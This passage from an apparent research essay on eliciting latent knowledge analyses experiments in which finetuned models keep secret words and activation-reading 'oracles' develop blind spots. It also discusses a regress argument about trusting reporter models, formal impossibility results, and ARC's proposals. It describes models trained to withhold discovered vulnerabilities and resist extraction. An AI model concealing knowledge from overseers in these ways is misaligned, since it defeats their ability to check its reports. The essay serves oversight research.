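The gap between the own oracles and the base oracle was small in the early layers, appeared around the middle of the network and grew towards the end. Bersia and Gaintseva then undid the oracle's training in a few layers at a time. Undoing it in layers 18 to 23 did the most to restore the word's probability. Undoing it in the early layers did not help, and undoing it in the last layers did not help consistently.

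This last test is better evidence than the probes. Bersia and Gaintseva point out that their probes on the targets could have learned to recognise individual finetuned models instead of words, because examples from the same model were in both the training and the test data. The probes inside the oracles seem to have the same weakness. The oracle probes also read activations averaged over the oracle's written answer. The leaf oracle's probe was right 98.3% of the time at layer 4, although the researchers say the target's activations enter the oracle at layer 18. If they do, the layer 4 probe could use only the words the oracle had already written. It could succeed if the oracle wrote "tree" for leaf targets and nothing similar for the others. That would still show that the oracle's answers depended on the secret, but not that "leaf" was present in the oracle.

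The experiment covers one base model, five words and one way of finetuning. The researchers caution that a secret word in a game may not behave like a hidden goal or a backdoor, and that they haven't found the exact computation that suppresses the word. Within those limits, the oracle now has the problem that the predictor had at the start, because its activations probably contain something that its answers leave out. The researchers needed another reporter, a linear probe, to extract it.

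### The regress argument

People want a reporter because they can't rely on what the predictor outputs. The blind spot suggests an argument that they can't simply rely on a capable reporter either:

1. Training determines a reporter's answers only on questions that people can check. Reporters that agree on all of these can disagree on the rest.
2. A capable reporter has knowledge and dispositions of its own, so its answers on the rest may depend on something other than the predictor's conclusions.
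3. The questions that people can't check are the ones they need the reporter for.
4. They therefore need an honesty guarantee for the reporter, meaning a reason to expect true reports on questions whose answers nobody can check. This is the assurance they wanted for the predictor.

A second reporter that checks the first would need the same assurance, and so on.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal result that supports the first premise. It represents a training environment as a diagram of causes and effects, in which developers can reward an answer only on the basis of things they observe. In one example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Nobody measures sunshine, so the reward can't depend on it directly, although the AI may be able to infer it.

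Suppose the developers judge answers about sunshine by what the reports suggest, and their judgments are always right in training. An honest AI that gives its best guess and an AI that gives whatever answer the developers would accept can earn the same reward. Later the rain gauge jams at zero, and both AIs have information that shows this. The honest AI infers from the temperature that the sky is overcast. The other says it is sunny, because the developers would conclude that from the report.

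Friedl and colleagues prove that no training based on feedback about behaviour alone is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem doesn't establish how likely a dishonest agent is. It also assumes agents that respond perfectly to any change in their environment, which no real reporter does, and it doesn't rule out training methods that look inside the model. ARC had already reached the same view informally, which is why its proposals penalise the reporter's computation as well as its answers.

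The first premise still holds when a reporter is given the predictor's activations. In another of Friedl and colleagues' examples, a drone streams its laser distance measurements to a person who can't interpret them. The person and the drone have the same data, but the drone may have a much more accurate model of what is in front of it. Similarly, people can record every activation in a predictor and still have no way to check a reporter's answers about them.

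Decoders that reported facts only they had learned support the second premise, as does the oracle that revealed censored facts without receiving any activations. The way Activation Oracles are built also supports it. Torrielli and colleagues explain that an Activation Oracle and its target usually share all their weights except for two small sets of finetuning adjustments. The reporter therefore starts with whatever knowledge and habits the original model had. If people distrust a predictor because of something in its original training, they have the same reason to distrust a reporter that starts as a copy of it.

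The argument doesn't require the reporter to intend to deceive anyone. A human simulator gives false answers because imitating people's judgements fitted the training labels. Bersia and Gaintseva's own oracles started from an ordinary Qwen, not a secret-keeping one, and none of their training questions required them to conceal a word. Ruling out bad intentions would therefore not be enough to make a reporter reliable.

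Honesty in the ordinary sense wouldn't be enough either. Friedl and colleagues call an agent honest if it accurately reports its own beliefs. The van reporter that assumes a speed of 60 km/h is honest in this sense, although it ignores the predictor's forecast. The guarantee has to ensure both that the reporter states what it has concluded and that its answer is about the predictor.

The argument shows only that reporters aren't guaranteed to be reliable. A reporter also has some practical advantages over the predictor. People choose its training questions, they can attach it to models whose secrets they already know, and it doesn't have to act in the world. The regress does little harm if each reporter is much easier to trust than the model it describes, which depends mostly on what the reporter can do.

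### When a reporter becomes a second untrusted model

Size is a poor guide to this. In the causal tests, an alignment map with no knowledge of language could still carry out almost the whole algorithm it was supposed to find. A better criterion is whether the reporter can itself tell which questions people can check. If it can, good answers to checkable questions are weak evidence about the others, because training may have left it with a different way of answering each kind.

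A linear probe can answer correctly on easy-to-check questions and wrongly on hard-to-check ones only if the predictor's activations already contain a direction for "true XOR hard to check". A language model can work out for itself how difficult a question is. Christiano and colleagues raise this concern about powerful learned models in general, which probably "know" whether an input could have appeared in their training data and may go badly wrong on inputs that couldn't have. A reporter could fail this way without any plan. It might have learned one rule from clumsy robberies, which evaluators could label, and fall back on something from its earlier training when a robbery is too sophisticated for the rule to apply.

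By this criterion, the linear probes on quirky models are not second untrusted models, although they can be wrong. A person can write down everything such a probe computes, and the remaining doubt is whether its direction deserves the label "true". LatentQA decoders, Activation Oracles and the verbalizers in natural language autoencoders are all second untrusted models. The small transformer that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained is probably somewhere in between, since it has no general knowledge but can detect what sort of conversation it is processing.

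### Weaker reporters and limits on computation

The simplest reply to the regress is to use only reporters that are too weak to have knowledge of their own. This defeats the second premise but not the first. A linear probe trained only on conversations with an ally ranked nearly all conversations with a rival backwards, though it had no beliefs or habits that could explain the error. The regress stops at the probe because the probe has no knowledge of its own to elicit. But a probe answers one question, which somebody has to think of beforehand, and it can miss knowledge that the predictor stores in unfamiliar terms, as the first linear probes did with the Othello board. In ARC's hardest cases, a correct translation would be more complicated than the predictor, so a weak reporter could not be correct at all.

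Another reply is to allow a capable reporter but limit its computation. This works against a reporter that needs a long calculation, like the one that factors a plate number. It doesn't help with the blind spot, because all of Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles have the same architecture and so do essentially the same amount of arithmetic for each word they write. A penalty on running time can't distinguish the oracle that is right 94% of the time from the one that is right 35% of the time.

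Substitution raises a similar difficulty. ARC based its penalties on the assumption that a reporter which ignores the predictor has to work out the answer some other way, which takes time. A pretrained language model did that work during pretraining, before anyone applied a penalty. Recalling that someone called Mohammad Aziz probably comes from Pakistan may take as little computation as reading his country from the target's activations, or less. A limit on computation is therefore much less useful for the reporters people are building now than for reporters trained from scratch, as ARC imagined them.

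### Planted facts and cross-checks

Researchers can also create more questions with known answers by planting facts in a target, as they do with secret words. This improves on labels from people who read the target's text. The planted word isn't in the text, so a reporter that only imitates a careful reader will often fail, and training on many such targets should penalise that imitation.

Planted facts also help with calibration. Torrielli and colleagues needed only five labelled secret words to tune their sampling so that agreement among twenty of an oracle's answers gave a good estimate of its chance of being right. But Bersia and Gaintseva found that oracles with a blind spot often put most of their probability on a wrong word. The twenty answers could then agree and all be wrong.

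The own oracles were trained on targets with planted secrets, but no training question asked for the secret. Such a question would probably have prevented the blind spot for that word, which is encouraging for secrets that the researchers planted themselves. But the oracles could still have blind spots for anything else that was constant in the same targets and that nobody thought to ask about.

A planted fact may also be unusually easy to detect. Linear probes identified the secret a target was keeping with at least 98% accuracy, even when the target was answering unrelated questions such as what 15 times 27 is. Finetuning seems to have left a mark on everything these targets did, and a reporter could learn to look for such marks. A belief a predictor acquired gradually in its original training might not have one.

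Finke (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, argues that existing test models fall short of the real problem in several ways. He trains models to look for security vulnerabilities in code and withhold what they find. He wants them to withhold an answer only when they think the overseer doesn't know it, to resist attempts to extract it, and to remain able to do the task better than the overseer. His best model is substantially more resistant than earlier ones and keeps the other two properties. This setup is closer to ELK than a word game is, because the model can find vulnerabilities that its overseer can't. But the researcher needs the answers to score a reporter, so the first premise of the regress still holds for questions whose answers the researcher doesn't have.

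Simple probes are useful for cross-checking an oracle because the two are unlikely to fail in the same way. Suppose an oracle has a blind spot for one concept in fifty, and researchers compare it with probes on 100 concepts chosen at random. The chance that they miss every blind spot is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. This would be a fairly good test if blind spots were equally common among all concepts, but researchers can only test concepts that they have labels for and that a probe can read. The oracle is most useful for the other concepts. Bersia and Gaintseva's probes could find "leaf" because the probes had been trained on models known to be hiding it.

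An auditor can compare several oracles without labels. In this experiment, an auditor with both the base oracle and the own oracle would have seen them disagree about "leaf", and following ARC's advice to take the more alarming report seriously would have worked. The method requires an oracle without the blind spot, which was easy to get here because the original Qwen had no secret. If a predictor acquired its hidden knowledge during its main training, there may be no clean earlier version to train a base oracle on.

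Another option is to check whether one reporter's answers are consistent across many inputs. Christiano and colleagues liken this to a result in complexity theory. A checker with limited computing power can verify many more claims by questioning two cooperating provers separately than by questioning one, because it is hard for the provers to keep a false story consistent when neither knows what the other was asked. However, this check would not catch an oracle that never says "leaf", because its answers are perfectly consistent.

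### What ARC's recursive hope covers

The remaining reply is to treat the reporter as a new predictor and elicit its knowledge in turn. Bersia and Gaintseva did a version of this when they applied linear probes to their oracles. They could stop after one step because the probes were far simpler than the oracles, but they could check only what a linear probe can read. A second oracle would avoid that limit, but its knowledge would have to be elicited too. It would train on the first oracle's activations and might also learn to ignore whatever was constant in them.

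ARC's report has an appendix about applying ELK recursively, but it doesn't address this problem. Christiano and colleagues want to apply ELK again to models that arise inside the predictor, not to a reporter that people have trained and don't trust.

In ARC's first case, the predictor does some learning while it runs. For example, once it has figured out which objects are in the vault, it might train a small special-purpose model to simulate how they move. This inner model may hold knowledge in a form that is new for every input, so the reporter can't learn a fixed translation. It would have to solve a small ELK problem for each input by training an inner reporter. ARC doesn't expect this to be too slow, because the predictor already solves a learning problem for each input, and a good solution to ELK should add little time to that.

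The difficulty is that the reporter might use plain gradient descent to train the inner reporter to answer as a human would, since this also gets the training questions right. Christiano and colleagues call the result a meta-human-simulator. Their appendix discusses a second reporter only here, and the first reporter builds it inside a single system.

In the second case, the predictor contains a model of the world and uses it to choose between plans, such as what to write on a scratchpad before making a forecast. People would want to apply ELK to the inner model. But the method the predictor carries out on the scratchpad may also build up knowledge, which would leave two smaller ELK problems instead of one.

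Christiano and colleagues suggest three ways to handle these cases:

- People could use imitative generalization, a speculative method that searches for the information that would most help people make good predictions or judgements. It would tell them where the inner learner is. They could then apply ELK to it themselves and use the answers to train the outer reporter.
- The model could supply a certificate, which is evidence that an answer is good. An example would be proof that the answer came from the fastest function that does well on a broad range of questions.
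- A solution to ELK might carry over to the inner level by itself. If training rewards a reporter for relying on the earliest parts of the predictor's computation, the inner reporter might have the same incentive. They don't find this particularly plausible for that rule or for any other they consider.

ARC treats reasoning differently from learning. If a predictor reaches its conclusions by logical deduction, ARC expects a direct translator to be able to read the deductions much as it would read any other variable, without recursion. So ARC's hope covers learning and planning inside the predictor, but not what a reporter already knows from its own pretraining, because ARC's reporter is an extra branch on the predictor that trains for one job.

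ARC also hopes to stop the regress another way, by finding a training method that would produce a direct translator in the first place, so that nobody would need a second reporter to check the first. If no such method exists, recursion can't help, because each level would use the same method and fail in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore called the ordinary problem, without learning or planning inside the predictor, the base case, and set the rest aside until they had solved it. They were unsure whether the base case made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. For large models that did learn or plan internally, they expected that the practical measures they recommended, including the ensemble of reporters, would almost certainly fail.
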